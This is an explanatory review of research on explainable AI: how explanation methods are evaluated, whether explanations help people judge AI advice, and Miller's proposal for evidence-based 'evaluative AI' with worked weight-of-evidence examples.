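Miller's complaint about testing therefore holds up in a milder form. Most papers don't include a study with people, and very few study the intended users doing their actual work. His other complaint, that researchers ignore psychology, has much less evidence behind it, because none of the larger counts measured it. Suh and colleagues left it for later work, but they found that 11 of their 253 papers cited the "inmates" paper. Five of those 11 had no human evaluation, about the same rate as among the other papers.

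### How "fewer features" came to mean "easier to understand"

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already set out what researchers could do instead of testing everything on its final users. They describe three levels of evaluation:

- In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of the system's explanations, and the researchers would compare the results with what doctors achieve using explanations written by people.
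- In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simpler task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will say about a new case, or say what would have to change for it to say something else.
- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. The researchers compute a proxy, which is a measurable property that is supposed to stand for how well people would understand the explanation.

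Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate after someone has validated them with people. Researchers often skip that step, for example when they use the number of features in an explanation as a proxy. People can keep only a few things in mind, so a short explanation ought to be easier to understand. Developers can't directly tell an algorithm to make an explanation easy to understand, so they tell it to use fewer features. Similarly, LIME caps the number of words in an explanation, and Rudin's rule-learning program penalizes each extra rule. Another team then builds a method that uses even fewer features and reports that it is more interpretable, possibly before anyone has tested either method's explanations with people. Nauta and colleagues list about 40 papers that measured the size of explanations.

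Preferring shorter explanations is reasonable, but Keane and colleagues found that most researchers who wanted few differences in a counterfactual explanation never said how many. Those who did gave figures from one or two up to 30. When a group at the University of Ulm finally tested this, people rated explanations with two or three differences well above those with only one. Always looking for a single difference would therefore be the wrong goal for an algorithm. These ratings didn't measure understanding, but Kulesza's study tested the song listeners' understanding, and they also did best with the fuller explanations.

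Closeness is another common proxy for the quality of a counterfactual explanation. The imagined case should differ as little as possible from the real one, and researchers use several formulas to measure the distance. Keane and colleagues knew of no user study that showed which formula, if any, matches people's sense of what is close. They point out that a house with 2.312 rooms is very close to a house with two rooms, but no buyer could make sense of an explanation that mentioned 2.312 rooms.

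### Why researchers leave people out

The usual explanation for why so few studies involve people is that they are expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim say that experiments on people require time, money and ethics approval that a machine-learning researcher may not have. Moshkovitz and colleagues also mention cost and delay, but label this anecdotal.

Paying ordinary people to take part in a study often costs little. In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) paid 48 people £6.50 each, a total of £312, to rate six explanations in an online survey. They also needed approval from a university ethics commission, and nobody seems to have measured how often this requirement deters researchers.

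Studies with experts are harder to run. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) mentions one study that needed four weeks of interviews with 11 astronomers, and another in which seven physicians assessed only 18 explanations. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) says that language processing researchers rarely run application-grounded tests because they take so long and apply to only one use. The effort involved is a good explanation for the shortage of studies with doctors and judges, but not for the absence of studies with people of any kind.

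Incentives probably matter more. In the sample that Moshkovitz and colleagues studied, 77% of papers proposed a new method, 74% compared methods with existing ones, and 56% tested faithfulness. A team can run an automatic test on every rival method overnight and put the scores in a table that reviewers can judge quickly. A small change in a method's settings can also produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could rate. These facts are consistent with conferences rewarding automatic scores, but they don't prove it. Comparing how reviewers treat similar papers with and without user studies would provide better evidence.

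Suh and colleagues offer more direct evidence that some authors think their explanations are obviously clear. They read 109 papers that mentioned people in some way but reported no human evaluation. Many authors implied, and some said outright, that a method was intuitive because it used plain language or gave short answers. Others said that their models were explainable by design and so needed no test. Lipton's objection to calling a model readable because of its type applies here too, since a short sentence in the reader's own language can still confuse her.

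Builders are also poor judges of their own work. Suh and colleagues cite an experiment in which experts were far too confident that they understood explanations they had helped to design. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, five of 34 people who had used explanation methods said they hadn't checked whether the explanations were correct, but expected them to be because they matched their expectations. That is how Jacovi and Goldberg's judge would go wrong. (The survey was small and most of the respondents were academics.)

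The same survey suggests that the "inmates" charge is a little unfair. The most common audience for the explanations was machine-learning researchers and practitioners, named by 62% of respondents. A developer who wants to debug her own model is the intended user, so there is nothing wrong with designing for herself. The charge does apply to the half of respondents who wanted to explain something to experts in other fields, and to the 29% who had non-experts in mind.

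The distance between disciplines is another plausible reason, though the evidence for it is thin. Miller and his colleagues point out that the social sciences have several hundred articles on explanation, all written for a different audience, and that AI researchers can't be expected to master them in addition to their own field. User studies are more common at conferences on human-computer interaction, according to Moshkovitz and colleagues. That could mean that computer scientists don't know how to run them, or only that different conferences reward different kinds of work. The organisers of an Australian workshop complained in OZCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018) that much research took place "in a vacuum", but several of them worked with Miller, so their complaint is hardly independent support.

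Finally, some researchers leave people out on principle because, like Jacovi and Goldberg, they argue that a user's opinion can't show whether an explanation is faithful. Nauta and colleagues report the worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match what people expect, and so penalise methods that describe the network more accurately. Others object that crowd workers are badly paid, or that other teams can rarely repeat the results. These are good reasons not to use ratings as a test of faithfulness, but they don't justify claiming that a method helps people without testing it on them.

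### When a proxy is enough

Miller's group says that proxy studies are valid, especially early in a method's development, and that purely computational problems are also worth working on. They never asked for a user study in every paper. Nauta and colleagues cite research on software design to warn that testing an idea on users too early can lead designers to abandon a good idea or pursue a bad one.

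Doshi-Velez and Kim propose that a paper's evaluation should match its claim. A team can use a computer alone to show that its algorithm finds equally accurate rule lists in half the time, but to show that the lists help judges, it has to test them with judges. By this rule, counts of missing user studies don't show how many papers are at fault, because that depends on what each paper claimed. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) repeats, at third hand, a finding that 97% of the papers in one review said that explanations serve users, while most included no user study. If that is even roughly right, a large part of the field would still fail to meet the rule.

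The defence of early proxies also assumes that somebody tests the method later. Of the 361 papers that Nauta and colleagues examined, only 49 applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one. Some later tests may have appeared at other conferences. But with about six papers introducing new methods for each one that only used existing methods, most methods can't have been tested much after they were introduced.

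### Scoring explanations against experts' criteria

Newer proxies try to build in what people want. Havaldar and colleagues worked with ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology to list what a good explanation should mention in each of seven tasks. For predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one criterion is that patients over 65 face a higher risk. A language model then splits an explanation into separate claims, throws out any that the patient's data don't support, and compares the rest with the list. Each claim gets 1 for a full match with a criterion, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none, and a claim that fits several criteria keeps its best score. For n claims with scores a₁ to aₙ,

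expert alignment = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

An explanation with one full match, two partial matches, one invented claim and one irrelevant claim would score 2/5, or 0.4. Invented and irrelevant claims count toward the total, so a model can't improve its score by padding the explanation with them.

This improves on counting features, because the experts only have to do their part once and the criteria are about medicine rather than length. But the experts had less influence than it seems, because an AI system drafted the criteria from published research and the experts left about 90% of them unchanged. The draft may have been very good, or busy experts may have approved whatever looked reasonable. Six doctoral students in machine learning checked the pipeline on 35 examples, and the experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and largely agreed with the scores.

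A more serious limit is that the score measures how plausible an explanation is to experts, not how faithful it is to the model's reasoning. In an example from Havaldar and colleagues, two models correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. The explanation citing the patient's age, 37, and visible distress scores low, while the one citing a temperature of 102°F and a fast heartbeat scores high. If the first model did rely on the patient's age, its explanation was accurate and gave the doctor a useful warning. If the second model's stated reasons played no part in its prediction, its explanation scored high only because it resembled a doctor's. The scores also had no consistent relationship with whether the models' answers were right. Havaldar and colleagues leave to future research how such explanations affect practitioners' decisions.

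### Language models in place of participants

Other researchers simulate participants instead of studying people. Moshkovitz and colleagues found simulated user studies in 4% of papers at the machine-learning conferences and in 14% at the 2025 language-processing conference.

Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues told the language model GPT-5.4 to act as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. In each role, it rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step. It produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings, which would be too expensive to collect from people.

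The researchers checked the model's ratings against those of their 48 paid participants. They used four explanations of predictions about one telephone customer and averaged the scores for each explanation on each quality, which gave 32 pairs of scores. The rank correlation was 0.69, where 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked all 32 in the same order.

That correlation mixes agreement about which qualities score higher with agreement about which explanation is best. Across the whole project, the model's average rating was 5.7 for clarity and only 2.9 for helping with the next step. If people also found the explanations clearer than they were useful, the correlation would be high even if they and the model disagreed about which explanation was best. Results for individual qualities varied widely. The model and the people ranked the four explanations identically for simplicity,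 but in almost the opposite order for helping with the next step (a correlation of −0.89). There are only 24 ways to rank four things, so neither result means much by itself. But a refused loan applicant cares most about the next step, and these results give no evidence that the model can judge which explanation would help her with it.

The check also averaged the four roles together, so it can't show that the simulated manager rates explanations as real managers do. The model also had no good way to judge faithfulness, and its faithfulness ratings were almost unrelated to the results of a test that deletes the most important inputs and measures how much the output changes. The ratings were higher for explanations that were more stable under small changes to the input, but this may be partly because one of the two methods compared was both more stable and more highly rated.

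Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest using their system to screen large numbers of explanations and decide which ones to test on people, and they say it doesn't replace human evaluation. Screening this way is sensible, provided it doesn't throw out the explanations people would have found most useful.

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose treating every automatic score for explanations as a hypothesis about a particular task. A lender could show a few hundred refused applicants explanations with high and low scores, and count how many found a mistake planted in their records. If the high-scoring explanations helped more people find the mistake, the lender could use the score to choose among new explanations for that purpose. It would need another experiment before using the same score to choose explanations that help loan officers decide when to overrule the model.

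## Whether explanations help people decide

Researchers who test explanations on people measure different things. Suppose a loan officer receives a model's recommendation and the reasons for it. The reasons might help her predict what the model will recommend for the next applicant, help her make better lending decisions, or only make her feel that she understands the model. In experiments, one of these effects often occurs without the others.

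### Predicting what a model will do

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people do better with a model they can read. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices, most with help from a linear model. The model had either two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw either its weights or only its predictions. Both models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

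In the first experiment, about 1,000 people guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 apartments, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two weights guessed the model's predictions best, while those who saw all eight did worse than people who saw no weights. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, but the result was the same when they repeated the experiment with new participants. Lipton had left open how large a model can get before people can't simulate it. Eight weights were already too many for these participants, though they earned a flat fee and had little reason to do the arithmetic.

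Being able to predict the two-input model didn't help people use it better. They followed it no more closely than others followed the opaque eight-input model, even though both models made better estimates than people did on their own.

The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models priced it far too high because they added $350,000 per bathroom without adjusting for how unusual three bathrooms are in a one-bedroom apartment. People who could see the per-bathroom figure had a better chance of spotting the problem, but they corrected the price less than people who couldn't see the figure.

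In later experiments, people who estimated every price before seeing a readable model corrected its mistakes better than earlier participants with readable models had. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of readable models essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the disadvantage arose because the weights gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the apartment itself.

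Most of the evidence about mistakes comes from one unusual apartment, so it doesn't show that readable models generally hide errors. But it weakens the argument that doctors will notice something like the asthma pattern just because they can read the model. The pneumonia researchers were examining a model when they noticed the asthma rule, while a doctor using it would be thinking about her patient.

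Guessing a model's output may also be too hard a test, since someone can learn part of how a model works without being able to combine all the parts into a prediction. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, including Zachary Lipton, therefore also asked people to change the output. Their 173 participants read hotel reviews and guessed whether a classifier had labelled each one genuine or fake. They then edited the review to make the classifier less confident, without changing what the review said about the stay, and could see the confidence change as they typed. On the training reviews, some participants also saw highlights on the words that an explanation method had scored as important. The researchers removed the highlights for the test reviews to find out what people had learned.

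No explanation made people better at guessing the label. Every group was right between 53% and 61% of the time, slightly better than chance. When the classifier was BERT, a neural network, LIME's highlights didn't help people edit the test reviews either. People who saw a linear classifier's own weights did slightly better at editing reviews for that classifier, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

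One explanation of BERT worked much better. The researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT, highlighted the words it relied on and listed the 20 words that counted most towards each label. People who saw this explanation during training reversed BERT's label on 32% of the test reviews, compared with 12% for people who had seen no explanation.

The imitation disagreed with BERT on about one review in eight, which is the fault Rudin finds with such models. People still learned something true about BERT from it, since their edits worked, but they didn't learn enough to predict its labels. Such partial knowledge would be equally useful to an auditor who suspects that a lender's model reacts to certain postcodes and to someone writing fake reviews.

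### How persuasion can look like help

An experiment on decisions can easily make explanations look more useful than they are. Suppose a program advises people on yes-or-no questions and is right a share a of the time. Explanations make people accept a further share d of its advice, and they do so equally for right and wrong advice. People then gain on the questions the program gets right and lose on the ones it gets wrong, so their accuracy changes by

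d × a − d × (1 − a) = d × (2a − 1)

If the program is right 87% of the time and people accept ten percentage points more of its advice, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points, even though they have become no better at telling good advice from bad.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out a closely related weakness in earlier research. In the studies they reviewed, with one possible exception, the program alone was more accurate than people working with it. In one study, people identified fake reviews with 51% accuracy alone and 75% with help from a program that was 87% accurate by itself, so letting the program decide alone would have given the most accurate results.

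Bansal and colleagues chose tasks at which people and the program were about equally good. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each group. Some groups saw the program's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

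When people saw only the program's answer and its confidence, they judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the program and 82% for people working alone. Adding an explanation left them at 88%, and explanations didn't significantly improve on showing the confidence in any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the program's answer made people less accurate when the program was wrong. On the book reviews it made them more accurate in those cases, perhaps because most people could see the mistakes for themselves. Better explanations didn't help either, since highlights chosen by a person were no more useful than the program's.

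### Making people think, and making it worth their while

People may simply not examine explanations closely enough. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried three ways of making them think before they accepted advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated program made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another one. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw anything. These are the shares of meals for which people chose the right ingredient to remove:

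| | No program | Advice and explanation at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the program got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The explanation listed the ingredients the program had recognised. People could have seen what was missing by comparing the list with the picture, but hardly anyone did. Although making people think first helped a good deal, they still did much worse on these meals than people without the program.

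Having to think first also seems to have made people less accurate when the program was right. Judging from the overall scores, they were right on roughly 67% of those meals, against 72% for people who saw everything at once. Some of the reduction in over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) therefore probably came with more under-reliance (rejecting right advice). On the full task, which included choosing a good replacement, only people who say they enjoy effortful thinking gained significantly when the program was wrong. Because everyone who saw advice also saw an explanation, the experiment can't separate the harm done by bad advice from any harm done by explaining it.

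In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that trusting a program without checking its explanation is a fairly sensible way to save time if checking takes as much effort as doing the task. Explanations should therefore reduce over-reliance only when they make checking much easier than doing the task.

They tested this with mazes, in five experiments with 731 people. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated program, usually 80% accurate, picked one as the right exit. For some participants it also highlighted a path to that exit. If the exit was wrong, the path went through a wall. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but made no difference on small and medium ones. A written list of the same steps ("left, up, right") didn't help, presumably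 because following it through the maze was hard work too.

People over-relied less when the mistake was easier to see. In one version, the path turned blue once it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

A path through a maze is an unusual explanation because it proves the answer, no matter how the program found the exit. In this case the researchers had produced both the answers and the paths themselves, so the paths could help people decide without being faithful to any model. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not let people check the answer. The points behind a credit score may show exactly how the model arrived at the score, but a loan officer can't tell from them whether the applicant will repay.

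### Explanations written by language models

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations from a language model helped with one kind of problem but not another. They first used visual puzzles in which people must work out the missing picture in a pattern. The 27 participants answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI system's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either a paragraph by a language model or a heat map of the picture. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after participants saw the answer and was 49% after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, hardly changed after they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after they saw the explanation.

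A second experiment with such puzzles divided 100 people into five groups. Those who read a language model's explanations corrected 16% of its wrong answers, while those who instead saw the probability a program assigned to each option corrected 37.5%. The groups were small enough that this difference could be due to chance.

The result was very different with LSAT questions. ChatGPT-5 supplied answers and explanations for 80 people in four groups, and the researchers arranged for 60% of the answers to be right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%. Those who also read the model's explanations scored 72.5%, higher than the model's own 60%. Those who read explanations by human experts scored 55.5%.

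Persuasion alone can't account for this gain in accuracy. With the explanations, people accepted 89% of the model's right answers instead of 62.5%, but they also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers instead of 27.5%. About two-thirds of the gain came from accepting more right answers, and the rest from correcting more wrong ones. The explanations plausibly helped because an LSAT question, like a maze with a path drawn on it, contains everything a reader needs to check the answer, while a paragraph about shapes is harder to check.

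Each group had only 20 people, though, who answered ten questions each, and even the best group failed to correct more than half of the model's mistakes. Somebody should repeat the experiment before a law firm relies on it, since Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit from written arguments about LSAT questions.

### What the experiments show on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. It reports them as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Whether people received explanations made no significant difference to either result.

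Whether the person or the program was better at the task to begin with mattered much more. In one group of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the program 73%, and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the program 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to accept advice about it. If that's right, it's hardest for explanations to help when the program is much better at the task than its users.

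The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers and again finds that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

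That is the most encouraging average so far, but it is weak evidence that the explanations caused the gain. Vaccaro and colleagues looked at many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gain is also measured against people working alone, and as the formula above shows, people can improve on that just by accepting more of a good model's answers.

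It would be better for every experiment to measure reliance on right and wrong advice separately. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found only 22 studies that did this. Those studies tested various ways of improving reliance, including explanations. Raees and Papangelis count a positive effect in seven studies, a negative one in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so they provide little evidence about doctors or judges.

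### Feeling that one understands

Social psychologists have found that people are more likely to agree to a request if it comes with a justification, even one that contains no information. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband et al. (2019) looked for the same effect with software. They gave 30 people nutrition recommendations from a prototype. One group got no explanation, one got a real explanation and one got an empty explanation. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones, but the groups were so small that the study shows only that this may happen.

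Bogus explanations don't always make people more likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, and gave some participants bogus explanations of an AI system's prediction. Fewer of those participants followed the AI. People tended to go with their own intuition about the songs, and most people probably have intuitions about songs more readily than about nutrition.

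How sensible an explanation looks also affects how accurate people think the system is. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Such suspicion is reasonable if the classifier recognises wolves by the snow behind them, but people would be just as suspicious of a model that had found a reliable pattern they didn't recognise.

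Experts make similar mistakes. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use standard interpretability tools to look for problems in models, and surveyed another 197 about them. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. This matters because data scientists are the most likely to use such tools to decide whether a model is ready for hospitals or banks.

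In Cohen and colleagues' LSAT experiment, the explanations that helped people most also got the highest ratings. In the meal experiment, however, the more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when the program was wrong. A developer who has only the ratings can't tell whether they match people's performance.

### Teaching chess grandmasters

Explanations may work better when the aim is to teach people something and they have time to learn it. In 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues published an example using AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. They searched its internal numbers for patterns that corresponded to strategic ideas, then kept the ideas that were missing from human games and that another network could learn from examples.

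Four grandmasters then tried to solve chess puzzles based on these ideas. They studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first.

Only four grandmasters took part, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. They were also among the people best able to work out for themselves why a surprising move was good. Someone reading a list of words that BERT associates with fake reviews has much less to go on. But the grandmasters had to find good moves without AlphaZero's help at the end, so they can't have improved by deferring to it. For its size, the result is therefore more informative than most experiments in which people only accept or reject advice.

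### Were these the explanations Miller asked for?

The explanations that helped people decide, a path through a maze and an argument about a logic question, both gave them claims they could check for themselves. This fits Lipton's remark that a useful explanation should present reasoning that someone could show to be false. It fits less well with Miller's emphasis on what people find natural, because a natural explanation may give them nothing to check.

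Miller could fairly reply that most of these experiments didn't test what he recommended. Highlighted words and lists of weights are only what he calls causal attribution, so their failure is roughly what he predicted. But that failure doesn't show that contrastive explanations or conversations would work, and far fewer experiments have tested those directly.

Bansal and colleagues came close to testing contrastive explanations. In some groups, the program gave reasons for both its own answer and the one it ranked second, so people saw a review's most positive and most negative phrases. In a pilot study, this seemed to make wrong advice less persuasive. In the main experiment, it made no significant difference to accuracy, and fewer people found these explanations useful. The researchers also tried giving both sets of reasons only when the program's confidence was low. People agreed with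 it less often in those cases, as they should have, but their final answers were no more accurate.

Miller had already objected to this kind of design because it leaves the user to compare the two explanations. If a book review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, highlighting both passages doesn't explain why the program called the review positive rather than negative. The explanation would have to show why the praise counted for more.

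A later team led by Zana Buçinca built something much closer to his proposal. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions*, from 2024, describes a program that predicted the foil, the answer a person was likely to choose, and then explained how its own choice differed. In an experiment with 628 people, those who received these explanations became better at making decisions on their own than those who received ordinary ones, and their decisions with the program were no less accurate. This is good evidence that contrast helps people learn, but not that it helps them catch a program's mistakes, which most of the other experiments studied.

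The results for interaction are less promising. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, gave 108 people questions about planning meals for diabetes. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had originally got right. One group got questions that prompted them to reflect on the suggestion, and another could give the system feedback, including how confident they were. Neither group's accuracy improved significantly. But each group had only 18 people, and prompting someone to reflect isn't the same as answering her questions. The small study described earlier, which compared a chatbot against fixed questions and answers, also found no significant benefit from conversation.

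Arora and colleagues' participants had perhaps the most freedom to explore. They made 7.5 edits to each review on average, so each of them saw how the classifier responded to about 225 different texts. Each edit was in effect a what-if question, yet they still couldn't predict the classifier's labels. Every group could edit the reviews, however, so nobody knows how they would have done without editing. They also had to think of the questions themselves, whereas a good explainer would have noticed which ones they had missed.

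Nearly all of these experiments put people in the loan officer's position of deciding whether to accept a recommendation. They are poor evidence about whether explanations help refused applicants, who might learn what to correct or change from an explanation that didn't help the loan officer.

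## Miller's later proposal to give evidence instead of recommendations

Results like these changed Miller's advice about programs that help people decide. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) cites several of the experiments, including those on apartment prices and meals, and concludes that explaining a recommendation does little to stop people from accepting bad advice or rejecting good advice. He now thinks even a good contrastive explanation mostly justifies the program's answer. For example, a doctor learns what supports the recommended diagnosis and what counts against the alternatives, but not why an alternative might be right.

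Miller proposes "evaluative AI", in which a program gives evidence for and against whichever options the person is considering, without having to recommend any of them. He calls this hypothesis-driven support, and he calls the usual design recommendation-driven support.

### Bluster and Prudence

Miller describes two friends who both have excellent judgement. Bluster always says what the right decision is, even when unsure, and then explains why. Prudence asks what the other person is planning, gives evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative, but never says which option to choose. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. But people listening to a talk aren't short of time, and a doctor near the end of a night shift might choose differently.

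Miller thinks Prudence fits the way people make decisions. He relies on Data/Frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed by studying experts. A frame is someone's working idea of what is going on, and it guides which data they look for. The data may lead them to adjust the frame or drop it. A doctor who suspects pneumonia listens for crackling in the lungs, and if she hears none, she starts to consider something else. Experts tend to reach a few likely frames by intuition and then check them one at a time. If a program makes a recommendation, the doctor has to work out both why the program made it and what is wrong with the patient.

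Miller also cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Recommendation-driven systems seldom provide that kind of evidence.

Miller's example of a hypothesis-driven system is a program that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions. It marks three of seven possible diagnoses as likely, without ranking them. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, she sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support it, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

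Miller proposes giving evidence instead of recommendations for decisions with medium or high stakes that someone makes infrequently, has time to think about and must answer for. When the stakes are low, time is short or there are huge numbers of decisions, a recommendation may work better. He also keeps his earlier findings about explanation, since a doctor may still want to know what favours one diagnosis over another, and the program still has to select what to show her.

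Evaluative AI is meant to help the loan officer, and it does much less for the applicant she refuses. But Miller suggests that the software should record the evidence for and against each decision and the reasons for rejecting the alternatives. The loan officer could use that record to explain the refusal.

### Putting a number on evidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a hypothesis-driven system around a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is

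log [P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

where P(e | h) is how often the finding occurs when the hypothesis is true, and P(e | not h) is how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it.

Suppose that one in five patients with a certain kind of cough has pneumonia, so the odds before the examination are 1 to 4. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The doctor hears crackling in the patient's lungs, which is six times as common in patients with pneumonia as in the others. He has no fever, which is half as common in patients with pneumonia. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

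| Finding | Ratio | Weight of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Crackling in the lungs | 6 | +1.79 |
| No fever | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Both together | 3 | +1.10 |

Adding the weights is the same as multiplying the ratios, so the new odds are

1/4 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75

and the probability of pneumonia is 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

This works only if the two findings are independent, both among patients with pneumonia and among those without it. If the program recorded the crackling twice under different names, it would count the 6 twice and arrive at 82%. Independence is especially doubtful among patients without pneumonia, because they may have anything from flu to asthma, and each illness causes its own cluster of symptoms.

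Here is what the doctor might see under each design:

| Design | What the doctor sees |
|---|---|
| Recommendation-driven | Probably not pneumonia, because the patient has no fever. |
| Hypothesis-driven | She selects pneumonia and sees crackling (+1.79) for it and no fever (−0.69) against it. She can then select another diagnosis and see the evidence on that. |

The recommendation is reasonable and the explanation is true, but the explanation leaves out the crackling, the stronger of the two findings. The hypothesis-driven screen leaves out the starting odds, which an experienced doctor may know and a novice may not. A doctor who doesn't know them may add up the weights, get +1.10, and conclude that the patient probably has pneumonia, although it is still slightly more likely that he doesn't.

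Le and colleagues expect users to mentally adjust the program's weights. If the program gives a high weight to dense hair in a photograph of a mole, a doctor who knows that the hair is irrelevant should treat that weight as zero.

### A test with house prices

To test the system, Le and colleagues asked 302 people whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Participants knew six facts about each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three prices according to how likely they thought each was. One group saw the program's answer and the weights for and against it. A second saw the same weights but not the answer they referred to. The third saw no answer but could look up the weights for all three prices. The researchers chose the houses so that the program was wrong about six of the 12.

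| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence only, answer hidden | Evidence for every price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time taken (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between how confident someone was and whether she was right. The third group's score was slightly better than the others', but the difference was statistically significant.

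Hiding the program's answer seems to account for the whole drop in over-reliance, because the two groups that didn't see the answer agreed with about the same share of its wrong answers. Showing the evidence for every price then reduced under-reliance from 41% to 24%. People who saw weights without knowing which price they supported couldn't make much use of them, and often relied on the facts about the house instead.

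In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw the evidence for every price referred to it more often than the other groups, and some noticed when two prices had about equally good support. But everyone in this group chose a medium price for one house that had sold for a high price. All the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one.

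### How much evidence people want before they say yes

A recommendation can affect the mistakes people make without affecting how many they make. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this by giving 290 people word puzzles. In each puzzle, participants judged whether a particular theme was present among 16 words. Some had help from pre-generated GPT-4 answers, which were right 70% of the time.

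Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Let H be the share of real themes that someone accepts, and F the share of absent themes that she accepts by mistake. Then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

where Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone with a higher criterion wants more evidence before she says yes.

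Suppose two detectives each assess 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects. The first accuses 69 of the guilty and seven of the innocent, while the second accuses 93 of the guilty and 31 of the innocent. Both are right about 162 of the 200 people and have a sensitivity of 1.97. But the first has a criterion of +0.49 and the second −0.49, and the second accuses more than four times as many innocent people.

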